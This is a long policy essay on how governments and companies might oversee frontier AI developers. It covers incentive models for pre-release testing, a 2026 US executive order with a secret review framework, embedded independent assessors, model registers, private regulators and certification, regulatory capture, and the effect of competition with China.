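|---|---|---|
| A tests | −4, −4 | −9, 5 |
| A skips | 5, −9 | 0, 0 |

If B tests, A gains $5 million by skipping and loses $4 million by testing. If B skips, A breaks even by skipping and loses $9 million by testing. Skipping leaves A $9 million better off in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so neither tests. Society loses out, because each test would have produced $26 million of benefits at a cost of $10 million.

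Now suppose the government opens a shared laboratory that cuts each developer's cost from 10 to 4.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| A skips | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Skipping tests is still more profitable, but only by $3 million. A penalty just above $3 million would now make both developers test, whereas before it had to exceed $9 million. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $6 million instead of $18 million.

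The laboratory also gives the developers a reason to support a law that requires testing. Each loses 4 when both test without the laboratory, so both have a reason to oppose such a law. With the laboratory, each gains 2, so a rule that binds both would leave them better off, even though neither will test voluntarily.

### When is a laboratory enough?

A developer gains c + g − b by skipping a test, where c is the cost of the test, b is the developer's own benefit from testing, and g is the business it takes from its rival by being the only one to skip. With the laboratory, c is 4 and b is 6, so developers test voluntarily only if g is below 2. If g stays at 5, the laboratory would have to bring the cost of a test below 1.

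A laboratory can also reduce g by testing faster, since a shorter test gives a rival less time to get ahead. For the largest developers, speed probably matters more than the price of the test.

Taxpayers pay for the laboratory whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose it costs them $8 million. The next table adds up everyone's gains and losses, leaving out the cost of enforcing a penalty.

| Policy | What the developers do | Net benefit to society ($ million) |
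|---|---|---|
| No laboratory, no penalty | Both skip | 0 |
| Laboratory alone | Both skip | −8 |
| Penalty above 9 alone | Both test | 32 |
| Laboratory and penalty above 3 | Both test | 36 |

The laboratory saves the two developers a total of $12 million, so adding it to a penalty is worthwhile only if it costs taxpayers less than that. If g is below 2, the laboratory is enough to get both developers to test without a penalty, and society is better off than with no testing as long as the laboratory costs less than $44 million.

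### The executive order of June 2026

The main real-world example is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version of the draft, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the two as nearly identical.

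The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for two shared services. One is a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where government agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm what they find and distribute fixes.

The other is a review of models before release, which works as follows:

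1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
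4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement, so a developer need not wait for the government's findings or act on them. The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so the scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

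The clearinghouse has the better chance of working if its use is voluntary. A company that reports a flaw in widely used software doesn't have to delay its own model, so g is close to zero. The company also benefits when others report flaws in software it uses. However, Ropes & Gray warns companies that a litigant could later subpoena the data they share, and advises them to check whether existing legal protections for information sharing apply.

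The voluntary approach has the advantage of speed. The order gave officials 60 days to design the review framework, and they were presenting it to companies by 4 August. Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law in December. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* argues that government should partner with innovators and not stifle them.

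### A framework that companies could not copy

The White House decided not to publish the framework, and companies it had not invited to the August meetings did not know what was in it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported leaked details of the framework on 4 August. According to people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Officials from several agencies would take part in the 30-day review. During that time, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models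 that were nearly ready for release, which gives reviewers a more realistic product but leaves less time to fix it.

The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, even though their developers cannot recall them.

Even the invited companies had trouble following the rules. A second report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), said on 9 September that they could not scan or photograph the final document and were essentially relying on memory. They still did not know how to begin a review or who would examine their models. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The document also had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face hack.

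Both supporters and opponents of stronger federal rules criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, said the framework could not work if only technology companies knew what was in it, Fortune (2026) reported. Adam Thierer, who wants lighter rules, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Semafor also reported industry concern that companies that had not been briefed might stay out because they didn't know enough about the framework.

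The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many models the government has examined, or whether any developer changed a model as a result. So the fact that the largest companies take part shows that a voluntary scheme can attract them, but not that it makes their models safer.

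At the end of September, Trump and six companies agreed on a second set of voluntary commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. Only the audits were later given a deadline, 31 December.

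### Assessors inside the companies

Developers release many models, so each can respond if the other skips a test. Suppose A and B have the shared laboratory and both test, but each will stop testing for good if the other skips once. A developer that skips gains 5 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps testing gains 2 on every release. Testing is therefore better for a developer that expects to compete over at least three releases, provided neither developer knows which will be the last. Without the laboratory, the arrangement fails because both lose 4 each time they test.

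Voluntary testing also fails if a developer can skip a test without its rival finding out. That is one argument for embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company and can see much of what its employees see. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called them "the key step for verifiability" of any agreement between developers to slow down. He made the promise in September 2026 without waiting for competitors.

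In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

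METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain information. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

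Two reports that METR published on 5 November show how redaction can work in practice. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both, a broader category than the list it had announced in October. One report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

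Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, though METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A company that writes its own risk report does not have to disclose what it left out.

The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR accepts that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

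That weakens part of SE Gyges's critique in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), published a month before Anthropic's terms. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

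The more serious criticism is that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The comparison with banking fails here, because a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners. METR's main protection is that it could complain publicly if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

OpenAI announced its own assessors in mid-November. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four assessors can cover more subjects than one, but a narrow scope could keep each from seeing how problems in different parts of the company connect.

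| | US government review | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can examine | Closed models, shortly before release | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's risk staff can | Matters within each assessor's agreed scope |
| Who publishes findings | The government, if it chooses | METR | The assessors |
| What the company can redact | The framework's confidentiality terms are secret | Information in preset categories | Confidential information |
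| Influence over timing | The company decides whether and when to submit a model | Anthropic cannot veto publication | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Who can end it | The president, or a company that stops submitting models | Anthropic, since no American law requires it | OpenAI, since no American law requires it |

### What could keep companies taking part?

In the game with a shared laboratory, a reward for testing worth more than $3 million to a developer has the same effect as a penalty of that size for not testing. The reward could be a government contract, a lower insurance premium, sales to customers who prefer tested products, or protection from lawsuits granted by a legislature.

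FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services, is voluntary, but companies generally need FedRAMP approval to sell those services to federal agencies. Ropes & Gray says a purchasing standard can also shape a wider market, and cites California's new certification framework for companies that sell AI to the state as an example.

Government purchasing has less influence over a company that sells mostly to private customers. If delaying a model by a month costs a developer $167 million in sales, a government contract worth $200 million a year could justify one such delay a year, but not three.

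In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a mill owner in Rhode Island, asked for a lower insurance premium because he had made his mill safer from fire. When his insurer refused, he and other owners founded a company that insured well-protected mills for less. In the game, if a developer paid a $20 million premium and testing reduced it by a fifth, the $4 million saving would be enough to make testing worthwhile.

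Mill fires were common enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked, but insurers have no similar record of AI catastrophes. A developer also has little reason to insure against harm it doesn't expect to pay for. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack. If courts make developers pay, insurance could become a strong reason to test, though its influence would then come partly from liability law.

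Business customers might come to expect an assessor's report before they buy, though mainly on risks to themselves.

Reputation can also give companies a reason to guard against dangers to others, but only if the public can see who is taking part and what the reviewers found. METR's published disagreement could embarrass Anthropic, but a developer that ignored the government's findings under a secret framework would not be embarrassed unless someone leaked those findings.

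Secrecy also makes it harder for the framework to gain legal force over time. Ropes & Gray note that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the standard by which others judge a company's care, but a court would struggle to apply a standard if even the participants could not take the text away with them.

Companies' strongest incentive to cooperate at present may be the desire to please the government. A source told Axios that they cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). This can work without a statute, but it depends on what officials currently want and how they treat companies that refuse. The order gives companies no enforceable rights against the government, so a company that suffered for refusing, or whose secrets leaked during a review, would have to sue under some other law.

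### Promises under pressure

Voluntary arrangements are most likely to fail when a developer has the most to gain by leaving. Suppose A discovers a method that increases the amount it could take from B by releasing first from $5 million to $20 million. Even with the shared laboratory, continued testing would be worth more to A than skipping once only if A expected more than ten further releases. Outside testing may also matter most after a breakthrough, because the new model is more capable than any the testers have seen.

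Some developers have openly reserved the right to change their safety commitments in response to rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly announces the change. A developer that promised to keep every precaution regardless of its rivals would risk losing customers to less careful ones.

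A developer under pressure can also weaken a precaution without announcing it. Duball, citing *The New York Times*, reports that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face hack, while executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. An embedded assessor might have noticed and reported this if it fell within the agreed scope.

AI companies have an uneven record on earlier voluntary commitments. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%. The scores reflect what companies had publicly disclosed, so a company that took precautions without disclosing them could score badly. Even so, many companies had given the public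 no way to check whether they were keeping their commitments.

Existing law could make some of these promises harder to abandon. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote its assessors' access and right to publish into the safety framework that California requires it to follow, the state could seek a penalty against the company for cutting the assessors off. The company could still amend the framework, but it would have to justify the change publicly.

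## Can governments regulate AI before they have the capacity to judge it?

A legal duty is only useful if officials can tell whether a company has met it, and in 2026 few governments employed many people who could judge a frontier model. A government can build that expertise before it imposes demanding rules, or impose the rules first and try to build the expertise afterwards. It can also license private bodies to do much of the judging, but it must then judge those bodies.

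### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to build capacity now and avoid heavy rules for the present. They make four assumptions:

1. AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
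4. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

The essay leaves others to defend the first assumption. If all four hold, a government should start on the institutions at once but not write detailed rules for systems that nobody has seen. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

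They would have developers publish basic safety information and report more sensitive details to the government in confidence, with independent audits to come later. They would also protect whistleblowers, establish CAISI in law and hire more experts than today's rules require, perhaps with a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had a replacement.

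The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money". They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the arrival of such a technology would repay the cost many times over. That reasoning would justify almost any safety programme, so it doesn't help a government choose between programmes. The choice matters because they would compete for the same few experts.

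### Is the cost to innovation negligible?

Winter and Bullock say their measures would have a "negligible" effect on innovation. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration dropped. By their account, it would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months, and none of the companies objected to the basic idea. Whistleblower protection also places little burden on companies, since its main drawback is an occasional unfounded lawsuit.

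The claim that the burden on developers would be small is convincing for reporting and whistleblowing, because frontier developers can easily afford the costs. It is weaker for audits. Winter and Bullock expect audits to be a small burden only if governments design them well, and they don't estimate the cost of any measure. A month's delay can cost a large developer more than $100 million in sales, so the claim also depends on testing not delaying releases.

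Building capacity could be expensive, and taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Thomas (2026) puts the pay of a top AI engineer at about $1 million a year in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, a proposal to copy the body that regulates American stockbrokers. At that rate, the $100 million a year that the House draft offered CAISI would pay for 100 engineers and leave nothing for computers or secure offices.

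### The cost of acting late

A simple hypothetical supports building a competent agency early. Suppose the agency takes three years to build, and a dangerous capability is equally likely to appear in any of the next ten years. If the government starts building now, there is a 30% chance that the danger arrives before the agency is ready. If it waits until the danger appears, it is certain to face that danger for three years without a competent agency.

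The same example shows a weakness in waiting to legislate. Even with an excellent agency, the government would be two years late unless the agency foresaw the danger two years ahead. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. They use the figure to argue against a hasty override of state laws, but it also suggests that Congress might not act quickly in an emergency.

The case for waiting therefore depends on whether a bad rule is harder to correct than a missing one. If legislators could repeal a bad rule as soon as they knew better, they would lose little by starting with an imperfect one. Winter and Bullock reply that rules tend to persist. That is often true, but the absence of a rule can persist too. An expiry date would make an early rule easier to drop.

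Their essay also mentions a compromise, a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. Legislators could debate the rule calmly in advance, and developers would face no burden until the event. But the essay does not propose a particular trigger or explain how to tell when the waiting should end.

A government may intervene in AI even if it has no rules for it. Thomas reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Winter and Bullock had warned in April that an unprepared government might regulate clumsily. Even without a law, developers faced a costly interruption, with no published standard to meet and no way to predict what would satisfy officials.

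### Rules ahead of measurement

Khan finds that OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law bases legal duties on definitions and tests that do not exist. For example, the blueprint uses the term "severe risk" in its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability but never defines it. An employee who lost their job after reporting a risk would have to persuade a court that the risk counted as severe.

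Such definitions can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Cyberattacks are much better understood than loss of control over an AI system.

Congress could override state laws on the day it passed a federal one, but CAISI might need years to develop the tests that the federal law relied on. Until those tests were ready, companies would face no working state or federal rules. Khan therefore wants lawmakers to pay as much attention to the order of these steps as to the list of duties.

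Missing tests are less of a problem for disclosure than for licensing, because a developer can still report which tests it ran and what it found. Khan suggests that developers file unredacted safety reports with a regulator, which could check whether the public versions leave out anything important. The filings would also help officials learn which tests are informative.

### What compute thresholds miss

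Training compute is one of the few things regulators can already measure, but it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), quotes the company as saying that many used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training.

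California's SB 53 also counts those later stages, so its threshold of 10^26 operations is directly comparable to the EU's 10^25. The table applies both thresholds to three hypothetical models.

| Operations used in training | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | Not a frontier model | No presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission can designate the model |
| 5 × 10^25 | Not a frontier model | Presumed to have systemic risk |
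| 3 × 10^26 | Frontier model | Presumed to have systemic risk |

Most 2026 Claude models therefore fall below California's threshold. Many probably exceed the EU's, although Anthropic has not published a figure for each model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer in California if it had trained even one model above 10^26, and a commenter on the LessWrong post points out that its largest models may well qualify. But SB 53 requires transparency reports and incident reports only for frontier models, so a developer could release an equally capable model below the threshold without filing either. Anthropic publishes safety assessments of its models anyway, but the law would not require a less willing company to do the same for models below the threshold.

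Better training methods make this problem worse every year. The same commenter guesses that methods introduced in 2026 roughly triple what a given amount of compute can achieve. If so, a developer could use 10^26 operations to train a model as capable as an older one that took 3 × 10^26, and the law would not cover the newer model.

Thresholds based on training cost also become outdated. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading model.

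They recommend letting an agency update the definition, since an agency can usually act faster than a legislature. The EU has partly done this by letting the Commission change the compute threshold and designate a model below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

A threshold based on what a model can do would be better in principle, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the law covered it. The state would therefore need competent testers before it could apply the law.

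Another option is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on limits to loss, and that no developer cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone could therefore miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

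### A register with an off-switch

Hadfield would have governments build the legal machinery for making rules before they settle what the rules should be. The register of frontier models would work in four steps:

1. A developer tells the government, in confidence, how much compute and data it used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, which tests it ran, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks.
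2. Expert staff compare the filings of different developers and build up a picture of the whole industry.
3. Commercial buyers check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a recruit may legally work. Software could repeat the check every time a buyer's program used the model.
4. If the state finds a serious danger, it suspends the registration, and buyers have to stop using the model.

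The buyers' duty would make enforcement cheaper. An unregistered developer would lose its business customers even if no inspector visited it, and a foreign developer would have to register to sell to those businesses. The system would also spread warnings. If one company disclosed that its model could disable a hospital's computers, the registry could ask other companies whether their models could too.

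Suspending a model would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded its weights, or a developer that used it only internally. Suspension could also do harm, since a hospital that relied on the model to schedule operations would lose it at once. Officials might therefore hesitate to order a suspension. A state could reduce the damage by suspending only dangerous uses, or by giving essential services time to change models.

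Registration suits a government with little expertise, because staff can collect filings before they know how to judge them. Deciding whether to suspend a model takes much more expertise. The plan gives officials time to develop it, as long as no emergency comes first.

### Registering agents

Hadfield's second register is meant to help courts more than regulators. Suppose an AI agent orders $40,000 of stock from a supplier and never pays. The supplier can't sue unless it knows who is legally responsible and where to send the legal papers. Companies already solve this problem by registering a name, an address and somebody who will accept those papers.

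An agent register could link each agent to a responsible person or company. The technical IDs that Chan and colleagues describe could carry this information, but a private ID scheme binds only those who join it. A law could require everyone who does business with agents to check the register. If an agent broke the rules, the state could cancel its registration, and others would stop doing business with it.

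Hadfield also thinks the law may eventually let agents own property and be sued in their own names, as companies can. That would make it easier to trade with an agent whose user was hard to trace, but users might then avoid liability by acting through agents with no money. Hadfield would require agents with this status to hold assets or insurance. The register doesn't settle whether agents should have this status, and courts could use it either way.

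### Private regulators in competition

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have also proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set a result that developers must achieve, such as not making biological weapons easier to build than they already are with other tools. It would license several private regulators, and each developer would have to hire one. The regulator would work out the detailed tests and rules, and the government would check whether its methods achieved the result. A regulator that failed could lose its licence.

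Competition is meant to produce better tests. A private regulator could raise money from investors, pay engineers well and win clients by finding a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety. Having several regulators also makes it credible to threaten one with losing its licence, because its clients could move to another. Hadfield argues that a government can often judge results even when it doesn't know the best way to achieve them.

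This is true of self-driving cars, because officials can count accidents. It is much less true of catastrophes, which are so rare that a lax regulator could have the same clean record as a good one for many years. Officials would have to examine the regulator's tests directly, which would take much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let them do without.

### Certification in return for legal protection

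Dean Ball's 2025 proposal would make private oversight optional. The government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. A developer that chose to be certified would receive a safe harbour from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

The value of that protection depends on how strong liability law is. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a customer uses a model to cause $5 billion of damage, and that courts would make the developer pay in half of those cases. The developer's expected cost is $25 million a year, so certification is worth buying at $20 million. If courts would hold the developer liable in only one case in ten, the expected cost falls to $5 million and the developer would not buy certification at that price.

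Ball's scheme would therefore attract the most developers where courts are toughest, and would then reduce those courts' influence. A certified developer would have less financial reason to take precautions its certifier didn't require. Victims would also lose a source of compensation unless the law gave them another. These drawbacks are acceptable if certifiers understand safety better than juries do, but not if certification is a formality.

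Winter and Bullock support well-designed schemes of this kind. They add that Ball's plan and Hadfield's both need a capable government office to license and supervise the private bodies, so governments would still have to build capacity.

### Industry bodies under government supervision

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a single industry-funded regulator called a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. It would be modelled mainly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers of frontier models would become members of the FARO. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, and a federal agency could veto its rules.

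A FARO could pay market salaries, which a government department usually can't. At first, annual outside audits would check only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. Once the FARO had developed technical standards, audits could check whether models met them. Google accepts that compute is a poor way to define a frontier model, and would use a threshold of 10^26 operations only until experts had produced a test of capability. Judging by Kaplan's figures, they would need to produce that test quickly.

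| | Hadfield's private regulators | Ball's certification | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | Yes, if they have built a frontier model |
| Number of overseers | Several, in competition | Could be several | One |
| Who sets the standard? | Government sets the result, private regulators the methods | Private bodies that the government authorises | The FARO, subject to a federal veto |
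| What can a developer lose? | Its good standing with the government, with penalties | Its certificate and legal protection | Depends on the FARO's rules |

By July the idea had support inside the Trump administration. Thomas, citing Bloomberg, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for a FINRA-style AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the regulator's effectiveness would depend on details officials were then deciding.

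AI companies have begun planning their own standards body without waiting for Congress. In September OpenAI said it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the body would have no government oversight and could open by early 2027.

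The American electricity industry has tried both voluntary and mandatory standards. Its reliability council, one of the bodies Google takes as a model, originally wrote voluntary standards for the power grid. In August 2003 a blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and official investigators found that companies had violated several of those standards. Congress made the standards mandatory in 2005 and put the body that enforces them under federal supervision. An industry body without government backing can write good rules, but it has trouble enforcing them against members that would rather ignore them or leave.

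### Will certifiers compete by being lenient?

A company that can choose its inspector has a reason to choose a lenient one. Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, later raised this concern about Anthropic's draft bill. Pollution control provides good evidence of the problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did.

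Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) tested a remedy on a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

Random assignment would be harder to combine with Hadfield's plan because private regulators could no longer win clients by offering a better service. A government could preserve some competition by assigning more clients to regulators whose tests found more real flaws.

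Hadfield responds that a lenient regulator risks losing its licence and all its business. Whether that risk deters leniency depends on how likely officials are to notice it. If leniency would earn a regulator an extra $10 million a year and its business is worth $200 million, the threat works only if the chance of being caught exceeds 5% a year. The government could achieve that by repeating one in ten of the regulator's tests, if the repeated tests reliably exposed leniency, but it would need its own testers to do so.

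Frontier AI may also be too small a market for private regulators to compete in. With five leading developers and three regulators, each regulator might have only one or two clients and a strong reason not to offend them. Khan suggests that with so few developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, which might be quicker to arrange and would mean that inspectors didn't depend on fees from the companies they inspect.

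### Can industry capture its overseer?

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. This can happen to public agencies too. CAISI has to recruit from AI companies because few other people have the necessary skills, and some recruits will expect to go back to those companies. Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would also help design the tests and supply the measurements. Khan would let them contribute but have CAISI publish its methods, seek independent checks and make the final decision. Khan also wants rules that keep staff out of decisions about their former employers.

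An industry body has the more obvious problem that members help to govern it. Thomas proposes several safeguards:

- Independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public and 10 industry seats.
- The supervising agency would decide which companies must join, because members could otherwise use the threshold to burden or exclude rivals.
- A levy on computing providers would fund the body, so that it would not depend on any one developer.
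- The agency could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body failed to produce an adequate one.

Under Google's less open proposal, all final audit reports would go to the FARO in confidence, and companies could respond with a plan for corrections before an auditor finished the report. Secrecy protects details that could help an attacker, but it would also prevent outsiders from noticing a weak audit. Publishing the main conclusions would make weak audits easier to notice without revealing how to defeat a safeguard.

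Government supervision is not a complete answer, because a second overseer improves safety only if at least one of the two investigates properly. Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. FINRA and the SEC both had authority over his brokerage firm, but neither uncovered the fraud before he confessed in 2008, even though the SEC had received detailed warnings for years.

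Industry can also influence which problems a regulator considers. Google would reserve its proposed new body for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and leave most other harms to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that the company is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Treating catastrophic risks separately is sensible because they require different expertise, but a company with products in both categories should not decide where the boundary lies.

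### Capacity without authority

A government could build an excellent testing institute but lack the power to act on the institute's findings. *Radical Optionality* is open to this criticism because Winter and Bullock leave emergency powers out of their recommendations, worried that governments would abuse them. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

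Their concern is serious, but leaving out the powers does not remove the danger. In a crisis, officials may stretch laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, as the export controls on Fable 5 suggest. A narrow power that Congress defined in advance, with a short time limit and a quick hearing before a judge, would be harder to misuse than an improvised one. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power has roughly this form.

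A regulator can also lose its authority by missing a deadline. OpenAI's blueprint would then permit the release automatically. Khan instead proposes a limited extension, so that a staff shortage would lead to a brief delay rather than automatic approval or an indefinite block.

Conditional powers work best where a test provides a clear trigger. Congress could, for example, require extra safeguards for any model that completed one of AISI's simulated attacks on a computer network without help. There is no comparable test for loss of control, so an official would have to judge when to act, and a court would have to review the decision.

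## How does competition between countries affect the choice?

A government that can judge a frontier model may still refuse to delay one for fear of helping a rival country. This is a common argument in Washington against binding rules, and the rival is nearly always China. The argument's strength depends on how large the American lead is and whether a rule delays development or only release.

### The case against delay

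Mark Zuckerberg argued in August 2026 that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk, because the leader may be only weeks ahead (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

If that is right, a one-month delay matters a great deal. Suppose a Chinese developer is three weeks behind an American one. For the last week of a one-month review of the American model, the Chinese model would be the best available. Companies in Brazil or Indonesia might build products on it, and switching later would cost them money. The American developer would lose revenue that it needs for chips, and could lose more at the next review.

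The White House has made a similar argument. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 on state AI laws said that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" for the country to win. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Vice President JD Vance rejected a "one-world governance structure" for AI in September 2026. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that existing rules already make companies responsible for harmful tools. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that would handle any AI bill, wants some guardrails but called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to do the same.

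### What does a one-month review cost?

A one-month review requirement could delay a developer by one month in total if the developer may keep working on its next model while it waits, or by three months every year if it may not.

Suppose American developers are six months ahead and each review delays a model's release by a month. If they keep developing the next model during each review, the delays do not accumulate, so their lead in released models falls to five months and stays there.

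If developers work in three-month cycles and must wait a month for officials to clear each model before starting the next cycle, they get only nine months of work done in a year. Losing three months a year would erase a six-month lead in two years.

| Rule | Lead after one year (months) | Lead after two years (months) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 6 | 6 |
| One-month review, development continues | 5 | 5 |
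| One-month review, development stops | 3 | 0 |
| One-month review in both countries, development continues | 6 | 6 |

In general, a lead of L months lasts L(d + r)/r months if each cycle has d months of work and r months of waiting for review. Cutting the review to two weeks would make the six-month lead last 42 months instead of 24. Hiring more reviewers can therefore protect competitiveness as well as safety.

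The laws in force in California and the EU do not make developers stop work. Requiring a licence to release a model, as in the MONITOR Act, need not stop work either, but requiring a licence to train one could, as could an emergency suspension under the FRONTIER Act.

Delaying a model's public release also has little effect on military strength, because the government can have access to the model before customers do, as under the June executive order. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about losing customers than about national defence.

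### How large is the American lead?

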